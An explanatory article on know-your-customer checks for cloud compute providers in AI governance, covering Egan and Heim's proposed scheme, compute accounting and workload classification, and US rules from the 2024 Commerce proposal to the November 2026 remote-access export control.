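# Cloud providers and know-your-customer checks in AI governance

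## What is a know-your-customer scheme for computing power, and why would cloud providers run it?

A know-your-customer (KYC) scheme for computing power is a proposed legal duty on companies that rent out large amounts of computing power for artificial intelligence. Before serving their biggest customers, these companies would have to find out who each customer is, who owns it and roughly what it wants the machines for. They would also have to keep records, report some customers to the government and occasionally refuse service. Banks already have similar duties, which governments use to combat money laundering and terrorist financing. Egan and Heim (2023) worked out the idea in detail for the United States in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*.

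### Compute, and why developers rent it

In AI governance, "compute" means the computing power used to train or run an AI model. It is measured in operations, each a single calculation on a chip. A chip's speed is measured in operations per second, while the compute that goes into a model is the total number of operations. Training is the long computation in which a model learns from data, and inference is running the finished model to answer its users.

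Training a frontier model, one at or near the current limit of ability, takes tens of thousands of specialised chips in one place. Training compute for leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, according to Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*. Few developers can pay for such a facility up front, so most use someone else's. OpenAI's staff in San Francisco, for example, developed GPT-4 on a supercomputer that Microsoft had built for them near Des Moines, Iowa. It held more than 10,000 advanced graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work, according to Microsoft's president, Smith (2023), in *Governing AI*.

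Cloud providers usually sell computing power as infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which a customer rents remote servers, storage and networks and runs its own software on them. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud sell it. Researchers in this field prefer the broader term "compute provider", because some of the largest users of computing power, including Meta, mainly supply their own.

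Heim, Anderljung and Belfield think regulators can control compute more easily than the data or algorithms used in AI. A large computing cluster is hard to hide, its owner can deny people access to it, and its output is easy to measure. Very few companies make the chips or run the data centres.

### What banks do, and what a regulatory intermediary is

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, oversees the American banking rules. Its *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* lists four duties. A bank must identify its customers and verify their identities. When a company opens an account, the bank must do the same for the company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The bank must understand the purpose of the relationship well enough to draw up a risk profile. It must also keep monitoring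 the account, report suspicious transactions and update the customer's information when the risk calls for it.

Finding a beneficial owner can take some arithmetic, because companies own other companies. The American test covers anyone who holds 25% or more of the customer, directly or through other firms, plus one person who runs it. In one example from FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), Betty holds 20% of a bank's customer through one company and 16⅔% through another. Her total is 36⅔%, so she counts as a beneficial owner even though neither stake reaches 25% alone. The bank must collect her name, date of birth, address and an official identification number, and verify her identity, for instance from a copy of her passport.

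Even in banking, where KYC is mature, it relies heavily on customers' own statements. A bank may accept what a corporate customer's representative says about the company's ownership unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on the answer. Since February 2026, FinCEN has also let banks skip the ownership check when an existing corporate customer opens another account, provided they have no reason to doubt the earlier answers.

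A bank that does this work is a regulatory intermediary. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) describes regulation as a relation among three parties: the regulator, the target whose conduct it wants to change, and an intermediary that may monitor the target or help put the rules into practice. Airlines do similar work when they verify passengers' identities, keep records and deny boarding. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses that comparison to argue that compute providers should be intermediaries between governments and AI developers. Governments otherwise rely largely on developers' self-reporting, and developers have growing incentives to obscure the results.

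A cloud provider is well placed to run know-your-customer checks because it has a contract with the customer, sends the bills and can switch the machines off.

### Rented access and exported chips

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the chips used for advanced AI. The controls applied only to physical chips, so a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet, and in 2023 no US rule required providers to verify who was renting them. Egan and Heim wanted to close this gap, and they also thought renting gave the government a better policy tool than export controls did.

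Heim and Egan (2023) compared chip exports with cloud computing most fully in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the Commerce Department that December. They wrote that an exporter can choose a chip's first buyer but has no oversight of later transfers and cannot change how anyone uses the chip. Buyers can also pool chips that arrived in small, harmless-looking lots. A cloud provider, which sells computing power by the hour, can keep checking who the user is, see how much each account consumes, and stop the service at any moment.

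Cutting a customer off works only while the customer still needs the provider's machines, a limit that gets little attention in the original argument. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and Smith observed in the same year that moving weights across borders was trivial. A customer who has finished training and copied out the weights keeps the model even if the provider then cuts off access. Cutting off access is therefore most useful against a long training run that the provider notices early, which is a reason to check identities before the run starts.

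Some members of Congress preferred a simpler approach, and a July 2023 bill would have barred support for remote use of controlled chips by anyone in China or Macau. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban. They thought it would be hard to enforce, would reduce the market share of American cloud companies and chipmakers, and would push China to build its own capacity or rent elsewhere. In their view, Chinese customers on American machines were at least visible, and a small number of chips would give them little they lacked at home.

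Part of this case depended on conditions that could change. In their comment, Heim and Egan wrote that existing models had not shown national-security risks serious enough to justify strong restrictions. They also expected American developers to reach the next generation first, so the US government would learn of any danger in time to expand the restrictions. Someone who doubts either point has much less reason to delay strong restrictions.

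### Microsoft's earlier proposal

Smith had already proposed borrowing from banking in May 2023, with a scheme he called KY3C, short for "know your cloud, know your customer, know your content". Developers of the most capable models would have to use licensed data centres. In sensitive cases, the company dealing directly with a customer would have to know who was using the model. AI-generated video and audio would be labelled for the public. Smith also suggested that data-centre operators might report to a regulator any use of compute that looked like a large training run.

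Smith took the plan to the Senate that September. In *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, Smith (2023) told senators that leading cloud companies already screened new accounts for fraud and searched for hostile users in order to disable their accounts. A know-your-customer duty would extend these practices. Smith was mainly thinking of customers who might use a finished model for theft or fraud, whereas Egan and Heim were thinking of companies renting enough chips to train a new one.

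Microsoft sells cloud computing, so it had a commercial interest in what any such rules required. Egan and Heim counted its support as goodwill that the government could use, but they also urged the government to bring in outside experts to guard against regulatory capture, in which an industry gains undue influence over its regulator.

Large providers already vet customers who are about to spend many millions of dollars. Heim and Egan argue that the law should still require vetting because some companies do only what the letter of the law demands, a tendency that directors' duties to shareholders reinforce. Vetting for creditworthiness also doesn't involve reporting anything to the government.

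### The scheme step by step

The scheme begins with a threshold, which Egan and Heim would base on the total operations available to a customer. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can convert hours into operations without looking at the customer's code or data. Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models at the time, a level only a handful of models had reached. The government would review the threshold regularly with industry. It could lower the threshold as better algorithms produce the same ability with fewer operations, or raise it if society becomes better prepared for AI.

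A customer above the threshold would have to supply:

- its name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered address and tax number
- the names of its directors, senior managers and board members
- for key staff and every beneficial owner, the full name with any aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and an official identification number
- a general account of what the compute is for, with details of anyone to whom the customer sublets it

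The provider would check these details against government registers. Egan and Heim expected most of the information to be readily available, because companies already give it to their banks. They also hoped that a new federal register of beneficial owners, due to open in January 2024, would help identify customers who hide behind shell companies. But in August 2026 the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced a final rule that exempts US companies from the register, and the deletion of the data that US persons had already filed. Foreign companies registered in the United States must still report their foreign owners, and the banks' own duties are separate, but a cloud provider checking an American shell company would have no federal register of owners to compare the company's answers with.

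The government would also define "high-risk" profiles, and providers would have to report customers who fit them. Some of the suggested factors can be checked against a list, such as the US sanctions list or the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. Others require judgement: owners or board members with significant ties to a country of concern, managers with posts at its research institutions, large flows of data to or from that country, or money of unclear origin.

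A request for far more compute than today's leading models need would also count as a factor, even if it came from a reputable American laboratory with its paperwork in order. This factor is meant to warn the government of a jump in AI capability.

Providers would keep records of the above-threshold compute they supplied or refused, for later investigations and as proof of compliance. Egan and Heim proposed a new unit in the Commerce Department to design the scheme with industry, run it and enforce it. The unit would draw on FinCEN and on the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that runs export controls. It could order a provider to pause or end service to a customer in violation. Egan and Heim wanted heavy penalties for providers that deliberately ignored their duties, because banks had largely neglected their reporting duties until a regulator imposed a heavy penalty. They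 also suggested rewards for employees who report violations.

A purely American scheme might send customers abroad. Egan and Heim therefore wanted the State Department to ask allies to adopt matching rules, beginning with those that host many data centres. Eventually, they wanted it to seek an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. They preferred persuasion but noted that the United States could threaten to withhold chips.

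Finally, the scheme would prohibit providers from selling above-threshold compute to any organisation on the Entity List without a licence. Other Chinese customers could still rent compute, subject to the same checks as everyone else. In their December comment, the two also proposed that providers tell Commerce every six months how much compute they had contracted to each region, so that officials could spot an unusual rise in use by customers below the threshold.

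### One customer approaching the threshold

One possible threshold is 10^26 operations, the figure used in Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Heim and Egan endorsed it as a starting point, although it is well above the amount of computation used to train GPT-4. They calculated that reaching it in 60 days would take at least 48,000 H100s, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, if the chips ran at 40% of their theoretical speed. At $5 per chip-hour, this would cost about $350 million.

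A hypothetical start-up, Fernhill, rents 16,000 H100s from month to month. With a third of the chips, it needs three times as long, about 180 days. Egan and Heim proposed warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold.

| Share of threshold | Operations | Day reached at 40% of full speed | Rent paid by that day | Day reached if the provider assumes full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 × 10^25 | 90 | $173 million | 36 |
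| 80% | 8 × 10^25 | 144 | $276 million | 58 |
| 100% | 10^26 | 180 | $346 million | 72 |

On day 90 the provider gets a first warning that Fernhill is a possible case. A second warning on day 144 leaves it 36 days to collect and verify the documents. Egan and Heim attach no separate duty to either warning; both are meant to help the provider finish the checks in time. If the checks are still incomplete on day 180, the provider must cut Fernhill off.

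The last column shows how much the result depends on the counting method. The provider can use the hours billed to calculate the most operations the chips could have performed, but it can only estimate how many they did perform. A cautious provider would have issued its first warning on day 36. The total also includes experiments and restarts. Egan and Heim note that these may bring a developer's overall use to two to four times what the final training run takes. Fernhill could therefore cross the threshold of 10^26 operations with a model that took only a quarter to a half of that number to train.

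Egan and Heim expected few customers like Fernhill. Because frontier training costs so much more than ordinary AI work, they predicted that most customers would either stay far below the threshold or pass it from the outset. They counted fewer than a dozen organisations training at frontier scale. Providers would also notice such customers early, because in 2023 anyone who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider. A single order for 48,000 chips would have triggered the checks before any of them started running. The warnings are a backstop for customers who increase their use in stages.

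The prediction holds only while the threshold stays near the frontier. Egan and Heim expected training requirements to keep doubling every six to 12 months. At that pace, the largest training runs grow between four and 16 times in two years, and a fixed threshold that once covered only a few giants starts to cover mid-sized developers. The threshold therefore has to be revised regularly to keep the scheme small, and the revisions also have to account for algorithms that make a given number of operations more dangerous.

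### What the scheme leaves out

Some dangerous models need little compute. Egan and Heim acknowledged that specific, less advanced models had already raised concerns about biochemical weapons, and that others could assist cyberattacks. For a sense of scale, training AlphaFold 2, a harmless system that predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human can, took fewer than 10^23 operations, less than a thousandth of the threshold in the example. A threshold low enough to cover models of that size would also cover a great many ordinary customers and overwhelm officials with reports. Egan and Heim left such models to other safeguards, such as intelligence work on known malicious actors.

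The scheme only partly addressed companies that own their machines. Egan and Heim wanted it to be open to covering them, but thought the President would probably have to grant new authority for this. In 2024, Heim and colleagues took the firmer position that a developer should not escape the rules by classing its own use as internal.

Egan and Heim also left out inference, the use of trained models. They focused on training new models and mentioned oversight of large-scale use only as a possible later policy. But inference uses the same rented chips, and an hour of it looks the same on the bill as an hour of training. A company that only serves a popular model to millions of people could therefore exceed a threshold meant for companies that train models, unless its provider can tell inference from training.

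## What can a cloud provider learn about a customer's AI work?

A cloud provider can measure fairly accurately how much computing power a customer uses, and it can often tell whether the customer is training a model or running a finished one. It normally cannot see which model is running, what data went into it or whether anyone has tested it for safety. This matters because a government can only ask a provider to check what the provider can observe. Heim and colleagues examine this question in *Governing Through the Cloud*, and experiments in 2026 have tested part of their answer.

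### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues give compute providers four roles: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer.

A cloud provider acting as a securer protects customers' models and data, for instance by making model weights harder to steal. Providers already guard their buildings, install security updates and run firewalls, while each customer controls which of its staff can log in. Heim and colleagues think these measures are enough to stop opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not state-backed hackers.

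A cloud provider can act as a record keeper, storing information about how much compute each customer used. If an AI system later caused harm, investigators could use the records to trace its developer. Heim and colleagues rate this role as highly feasible because providers already keep such records for billing and fraud detection.

Verification means checking what a customer says. If a developer says it trained several small models, none large enough to report to the government, the provider could compare that account with the pattern of use on its machines. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably verify identities and work out the type and size of a large job. They found no way to check the details of a customer's code or data without reading them.

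A provider acting as an enforcer limits or refuses service. It might withhold the chips for a very large training run until the developer proves that it has notified the government. It could also slow or pause a suspicious job while officials investigate. Providers already can and do shut down accounts, but they can't shut down a particular model because they don't know which models their customers are running.

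In many cases, Heim and colleagues would have the provider keep the records and hand them over only when the law requires it, for example under a warrant. Regulators might still require automatic reports of a few events, such as a very large training run. Most customers' records would then stay with the provider.

### The data a provider holds

Heim and colleagues sort the available data into five layers. They relied on providers' privacy policies, other public documents and six interviews with commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024.

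| Layer | Examples | What it reveals | Do providers already collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, card data, internet addresses | Who is paying, and where users log in from | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Chips rented, hours of use | The most operations the customer could have run | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between servers | Whether many machines are working on one job | Yes | Partly, at a cost in efficiency |
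| Chip | How busy each chip's cores and memory are | Roughly how many operations ran, and clues to the type of job | Some do | Partly, at a cost in efficiency |
| Code and data | Program, training data, settings | What the customer is building | No | Depends on the method of checking |

Fernhill, the hypothetical start-up that rents 16,000 H100 chips, would have the same bill after 90 days whether it had trained one large model, trained a dozen small ones or run a chatbot. If cluster data show that all 16,000 chips keep exchanging data in a regular pattern, they are probably working on one job. Readings from the chips show how heavily they are being used. But the first four layers don't show whether Fernhill is training on ordinary text or on the genetic sequences of viruses.

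The chip layer is less dependable than it appears in the table. Some customers rent "bare metal", meaning whole machines on which they install all the software themselves. The provider still controls the network but has more trouble getting readings from inside those machines.

### Compute accounting

Compute accounting is the name Heim and colleagues give to estimating how many operations a customer has used. The basic formula is:

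operations = number of chips × peak rate per chip × utilisation × time

The peak rate is the most operations a chip can perform each second. Utilisation is the share of that peak that chips reach in practice. Chips fall short of the peak because they spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another.

A footnote in the paper applies this formula to 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order, and arrives at about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. The formula actually gives far fewer H100s.

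The first step is to find the right peak rate. NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion operations per second for the main version of the H100 when it works with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. An asterisk marks the figure, and the footnote in an earlier data sheet from NVIDIA (2024) explains that the rate is half as high without "sparsity". Sparsity is a shortcut that skips some of the calculations in models with a suitable pattern of zeros, and NVIDIA credits it with doubling the chip's performance. Large training runs generally don't use it, so the relevant peak is about 989 trillion. The rest is arithmetic:

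- 90 days × 86,400 seconds = 7,776,000 seconds
- 989 trillion × 0.34 = about 336 trillion operations per second for each chip
- 336 trillion × 7,776,000 = about 2.6 × 10^21 operations for each chip over the 90 days
- 10^26 ÷ (2.6 × 10^21) = about 38,000 chips

Heim and colleagues do not explain their higher figure. The run would need 60,000 chips only if each had a peak of about 630 trillion operations per second, or if utilisation were about 22%. Using the slower version of the H100, with its early listed peak of 800 trillion without sparsity, still only raises the number to about 47,000. Heim and Egan's earlier estimate of 48,000 chips for a 60-day run fits a peak of 989 trillion. The 60,000 figure therefore looks like a mistake or the result of an unstated assumption. If a provider used it to decide whom to check, a customer with 40,000 chips could pass the threshold in 90 days without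 attracting attention.

Utilisation is the hardest term to determine. A provider can assume a typical value (Heim and colleagues call this the theoretical method) or take measurements (the empirical method). Many chips contain counters that record how many instructions they have carried out. A provider can also estimate the work from traffic to and from a chip's memory, or from its power use, although power use isn't proportional to the number of operations.

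Both methods give an upper limit on the computation used by any single job, because a customer may divide its chips among several jobs. This limit is often enough, since the provider does not need to ask what the chips were doing if the customer could not have reached the threshold with every chip running at full speed. Heim and colleagues also want providers to record the rate of use alongside the total, which would help expose a customer who splits one training run among several companies.

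### How training differs from inference

Once a customer could have passed the threshold, the type of work matters. Workload classification means inferring that type from technical data, without reading the customer's code.

A provider can distinguish training from inference because training involves extra steps. In both, the model processes data in a forward pass. In training, the software then works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, and updates the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that when training uses many chips, each chip also handles a different batch of data and must share its results with the others. Chips answering separate users have much less to exchange. The same report cautions that newer ways of training across distant sites could make this difference useless as a clue.

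Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to stand out in several ways. It would use tens of thousands of chips and keep them busy at a fairly constant level. The chips would exchange data in recognisable patterns, but little data would pass between the cluster and the internet.

They suggest that a provider start with the few hardware set-ups large enough for frontier training and collect examples of known jobs on each. The provider could use these examples to write simple rules or to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort jobs. Customers would declare what they planned to run, the classifier would check the declarations, and staff would follow up on doubtful cases.

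### The MIT Supercloud study

The main evidence for this plan in 2024 came from a university computing centre. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released data on 3,430 labelled jobs from ten families of neural networks, including image, language and graph models. The data included seven readings for each chip, such as its temperature, its power draw and how busy it was. Their best classifier identified the right network about 93% of the time. In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) raised this to just over 95%, mainly by summarising each whole job instead of one short stretch of it.

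Heim and colleagues gave three reasons why the result might not carry over to frontier training. The researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, probably with more uniform software and data than real customers use. Such studies also covered only a few types and sizes of hardware. Even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

A more basic problem is that the study did not test whether classifiers can tell training from inference. All the labelled jobs were training jobs, so the classifiers learned only to tell one network from another. Later writers have sometimes missed this. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites the 95% as accuracy "in identifying AI training" and rates workload classification as ready for use where customers cooperate. The Supercloud data show that different jobs leave different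 traces on a chip, but they cannot support that rating by themselves.

### Tests in 2026

Better evidence came in June 2026, when Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* tested directly whether a classifier could recognise training. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop part to the B200 used in data centres. The jobs included training, inference and unrelated work such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second they took nine standard readings, including power, temperature and memory use, which any recent Nvidia chip supplies without slowing down. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly labelled about 3% of non-training work as training.

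Whether a 3% false-alarm rate is acceptable depends on how many customers the provider screens. Among 1,000 customers who were not training anything, it would mean about 30 false alarms. If the provider first excludes everyone below the compute threshold, it may have only a few dozen customers left, and would then expect about one false alarm. The rate may also fall with longer observation, because Rahman and Tajdari scored 30-second stretches of data and a provider can watch a large job for weeks.

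In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of a single H200 and recorded the current for five seconds at a time, without using the chip's own readings. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models it had not been trained on. A probe like this could help a provider identify the workloads of bare-metal customers, whose machines give it fewer readings.

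These results make workload classification much more plausible than it was in 2024, though mainly for cooperative customers. Both teams also tried to disguise training as something else, and some disguises worked part of the time. The tests were also far smaller than a frontier run, which uses tens of thousands of chips. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight at once, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one.

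### Reinforcement learning blurs the line

Neither team tested reinforcement learning, which has become an important part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, such as a mathematics problem, and software scores them. The developer then adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely and repeats the process with the changed model.

During reinforcement learning, developers run inference to generate the model's attempts. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that they use the same software for this as they use to serve customers. They also have to generate new attempts as the model changes. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a technical guide, this stage takes up most of the running time.

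A classifier that analyzes 30 seconds of such a run could therefore detect only inference and mislabel the run as a whole. Monitoring for longer should reveal the switch between generating attempts and updating weights, unless the developer gives each task its own chips, in which case most of the chips might never show signs of training. Internet traffic could still help, since a chatbot sends its answers to users and a training run mostly doesn't. But a company that uses a model only for its own research would also send little out.

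This matters more when reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of training compute. Reinforcement learning for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to train the underlying model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook that gives these figures, predicts that the share will keep growing. A provider that misses the reinforcement learning still sees nearly all of the training when the share is 5%, but it could badly underestimate how much compute had gone into a model if the share reached half.

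Inference also uses more compute than it once did. Developers can get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or try many times, and *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that this sometimes takes as much compute as a small training run. Heavy compute use is therefore weaker evidence of training than it used to be.

### Code, data and confidential computing

Providers do not collect some of the information regulators most want. A provider cannot normally tell whether a developer trained on a forbidden dataset, ran a required safety test or deployed an unapproved model. Heim and colleagues reject the idea of letting providers read customers' code and data to find out. Providers promise not to read these except to keep their systems running or when the law requires it.

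Confidential computing might let a customer prove one fact and keep the rest private. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that shields code and data even from the owner of the machine. Suppose a regulator requires a particular safety test:

1. The customer loads its model and the agreed test into the protected environment.
2. The chip runs the test there, out of the provider's sight.
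3. The hardware produces a signed statement of which program ran and what score the model received.
4. The provider or regulator checks the signature and sees the score, but not the model.

NVIDIA built the hardware for this into the H100 and kept it in Blackwell, the next generation. Cloud companies sell services that use such environments, mainly to keep data secret. Proving facts to a regulator is a newer use, and in 2024 Heim and colleagues wrote that nobody had fully validated it in commercial operation. Proofs about training were further behind. One method for checking a developer's training data, for example, still required the developer to show sensitive data to the checker.

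Ansari places cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware. In 2026 a provider could offer a customer a sealed environment, but a government still could not rely on such an environment to prove how a frontier model was trained.

Even a perfect proof would cover only the jobs that the customer chose to prove. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) addresses this by basing verification on compute accounting, which requires the customer to account for all its large-scale compute and treats any gap as a warning. If Fernhill had used 5 × 10^25 operations and could prove what it did with 4 × 10^25 of them, the provider would know that 10^25 were unaccounted for and could ask what they were used for.

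## What has the US government proposed, and what is in force?

As of early December 2026, no general federal rule requires American cloud providers to run know-your-customer checks on their AI customers. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring these checks for foreign customers, but it appears never to have finalised the rule. An export control that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires suppliers of advanced chips to get a licence if they know that a data centre abroad will use the chips to provide substantial computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

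### Executive Orders 13984 and 14110

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended. It was a response to foreign hackers who rented American servers for their attacks and moved to new ones before investigators could trace them. Trump directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to verify the identity of foreign account holders. Commerce could also restrict accounts for people or countries linked to cyberattacks. The proposed rules were due within 180 days, but Commerce took three years to issue them.

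In section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to propose two further duties for cloud providers. Providers would have to report any foreign person who rented their machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. They would also have to make sure that foreign companies reselling their computing power verified customers' identities.

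Biden's order contained an interim definition of such a model, to be used until Commerce wrote its own. It had two conditions, and a model had to meet both:

- training the model took more than 10^26 operations
- the training ran on a cluster in a single data centre, with fast internal connections, that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second

The second condition corresponds to about 101,000 H100 chips working with 16-bit numbers. Fernhill, the hypothetical start-up with 16,000 H100s, would have only a sixth of that speed but could still pass 10^26 operations in 180 days. Even if Fernhill were foreign, its provider would not have had to report anything unless the chips were part of a much larger cluster.

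Section 4.2 also used the same two thresholds for separate reporting duties. Developers were to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and companies were to report any cluster they owned that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. These duties covered American companies, but they relied on self-reporting, and cloud providers had no role in checking the reports.

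### The proposed rule of January 2024

The U.S. Department of Commerce published its *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* on 29 January 2024. The rule would cover every US person or company that offers IaaS, whatever its size. It would also cover free trials and bare-metal servers.

Each provider would need a written Customer Identification Program. The provider would first have to find out whether a new customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. If they all were, the rule would require nothing further. If any were foreign, the provider would have to collect their name, address, means of payment, email address and telephone number, and record the internet addresses used to reach the account, with the date and time of each visit. The definition of a beneficial owner is close to the one banks use, with the same 25% ownership test, so an American start-up with one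 large foreign shareholder would fall partly under the rule.

Before opening an account, the provider would have to verify identities, using documents or other means, well enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. The program would also have to set out when to refuse, restrict or close an account if verification failed. Providers would have to keep the records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used, and certify their programs to Commerce every year.

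Foreign resellers would need their own programs. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the government would have no direct way to enforce this abroad. It would rely on the American provider, which would have to drop a reseller within 30 days if it knew the reseller had not fixed its failings.

#### Reports on AI training

The duty to report AI training would apply to far fewer customers. A provider would have to report when it had "knowledge" of a transaction that could result in a foreign person training a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The proposed rule gives no compute threshold for such models, because Commerce planned to publish the technical conditions separately and revise them over time.

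If a British laboratory rented chips for such a model from a reseller in Dublin, the reseller would have 15 days to report to its American provider, and the provider would have to pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. If the laboratory rented directly from the provider, the provider would have 15 days to report to Commerce. In either case, the provider would have 15 days to answer any request from Commerce for more information.

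The report would identify the customer and estimate the training run's number of operations, start and end dates, and type of chip. It would describe how the customer protected its model weights and list any thefts or other serious security failures from the past four years. The customer would not have to wait for approval before it started training.

The duty to report could also arise after the contract was signed. In one of Commerce's examples, a training run does not initially meet the technical conditions, but changes during training give the provider reason to believe the model will meet them, so the transaction becomes reportable. In another, an American company invests in a foreign one partly by giving it cloud credits, and has reason to believe the foreign company will use them to train a covered model.

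#### Special measures, exemptions and penalties

Commerce could also impose "special measures" that go beyond identity checks. It could prohibit or set conditions on accounts for a particular foreign person who repeatedly used American cloud services for cyberattacks, or for customers in a whole country if a significant number of people there obtained or resold the services for that purpose. Providers would have at least 180 days to comply, and a measure would lapse after 365 days unless Commerce extended it. Without an extension, a measure might therefore bind providers for only about six months. The 180-day compliance period is also slow for dealing with hackers who change servers quickly.

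Providers could earn an exemption from the identity checks by running an approved program to detect and stop abuse of their services. Commerce would also consider how much they cooperated with law enforcement. Exempt providers would still have to file reports on AI training.

The maximum civil penalty would be $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a contract the size of Fernhill's, worth about $346 million over 180 days, the maximum would be roughly $692 million. Wilful violations could bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

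### Different customers from Egan and Heim's

The proposed rule resembles Egan and Heim's scheme, but the two would mostly apply to different customers. Egan and Heim wanted checks on the few organisations, American or foreign, that rent enough compute to train a frontier model. Commerce's proposal would require a student in Brazil who opened a free trial account to prove her identity, while an American laboratory with only American owners could rent 100,000 chips with no check beyond confirming its nationality. Both schemes would cover foreign customers training very large models.

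The difference arises because the proposal came from an order about hacking. An attacker may need only one cheap server, so a compute threshold would defeat the purpose of the identity checks. Someone worried about dangerous new AI models has little reason to check small accounts and no obvious reason to exempt Americans.

California's SB 1047 came closer to Egan and Heim's design. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer, domestic or foreign, renting enough compute to train a covered model. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

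### What survived January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 but left his own Order 13984 in place. Order 13984 still supports the identity checks on foreign customers, the special measures and the exemptions. The AI training reports and the extension of identity checks to resellers' customers came from Biden's order and lost that basis. Commerce could in principle finalise the parts based on Order 13984 and drop the others.

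The US Commerce Department does not appear to have finalized its proposed know-your-customer rule for cloud providers. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the proposal as "not yet enacted" in March 2025. No final rule or formal withdrawal is known since then, so the proposal seems to be pending, although its status in December 2026 is uncertain. The proposal is not binding, and American providers that check foreign customers today do so for other reasons, such as fraud prevention and sanctions law.

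### From the AI Diffusion Rule to the November 2026 rule

Meanwhile, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was restricting exports of the chips themselves. Since late 2023, suppliers had needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere outside the United States if the buyer was headquartered in China. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, this requirement applies even when the exporter doesn't know who owns the buyer. But it didn't cover Chinese companies renting access to the chips, for instance in a Malaysian company's data centre.

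In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips with different terms for different groups of countries. It also controlled the weights of some models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For certain shipments to 18 favoured places, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, the buyer would have had to promise not to transfer the chips elsewhere. According to a summary published by JD Supra, the promise also covered renting out access through IaaS. For shipments above 253 million units of total processing performance (TPP), BIS would have had to receive the promise before the chips left.

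Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. That month, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded it 18 months later, in the same document that introduced the new controls on remote access.

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), is an interim final rule, meaning it took effect on publication while BIS was still collecting comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. It uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as a recent executive order requires.

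#### When a supplier needs a licence

The new control covers anyone who exports advanced chips, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country. They need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to give more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies from the listed countries. These are Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them. BIS decides applications case by case.

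TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold equals the combined TPP of about 760 H100s.

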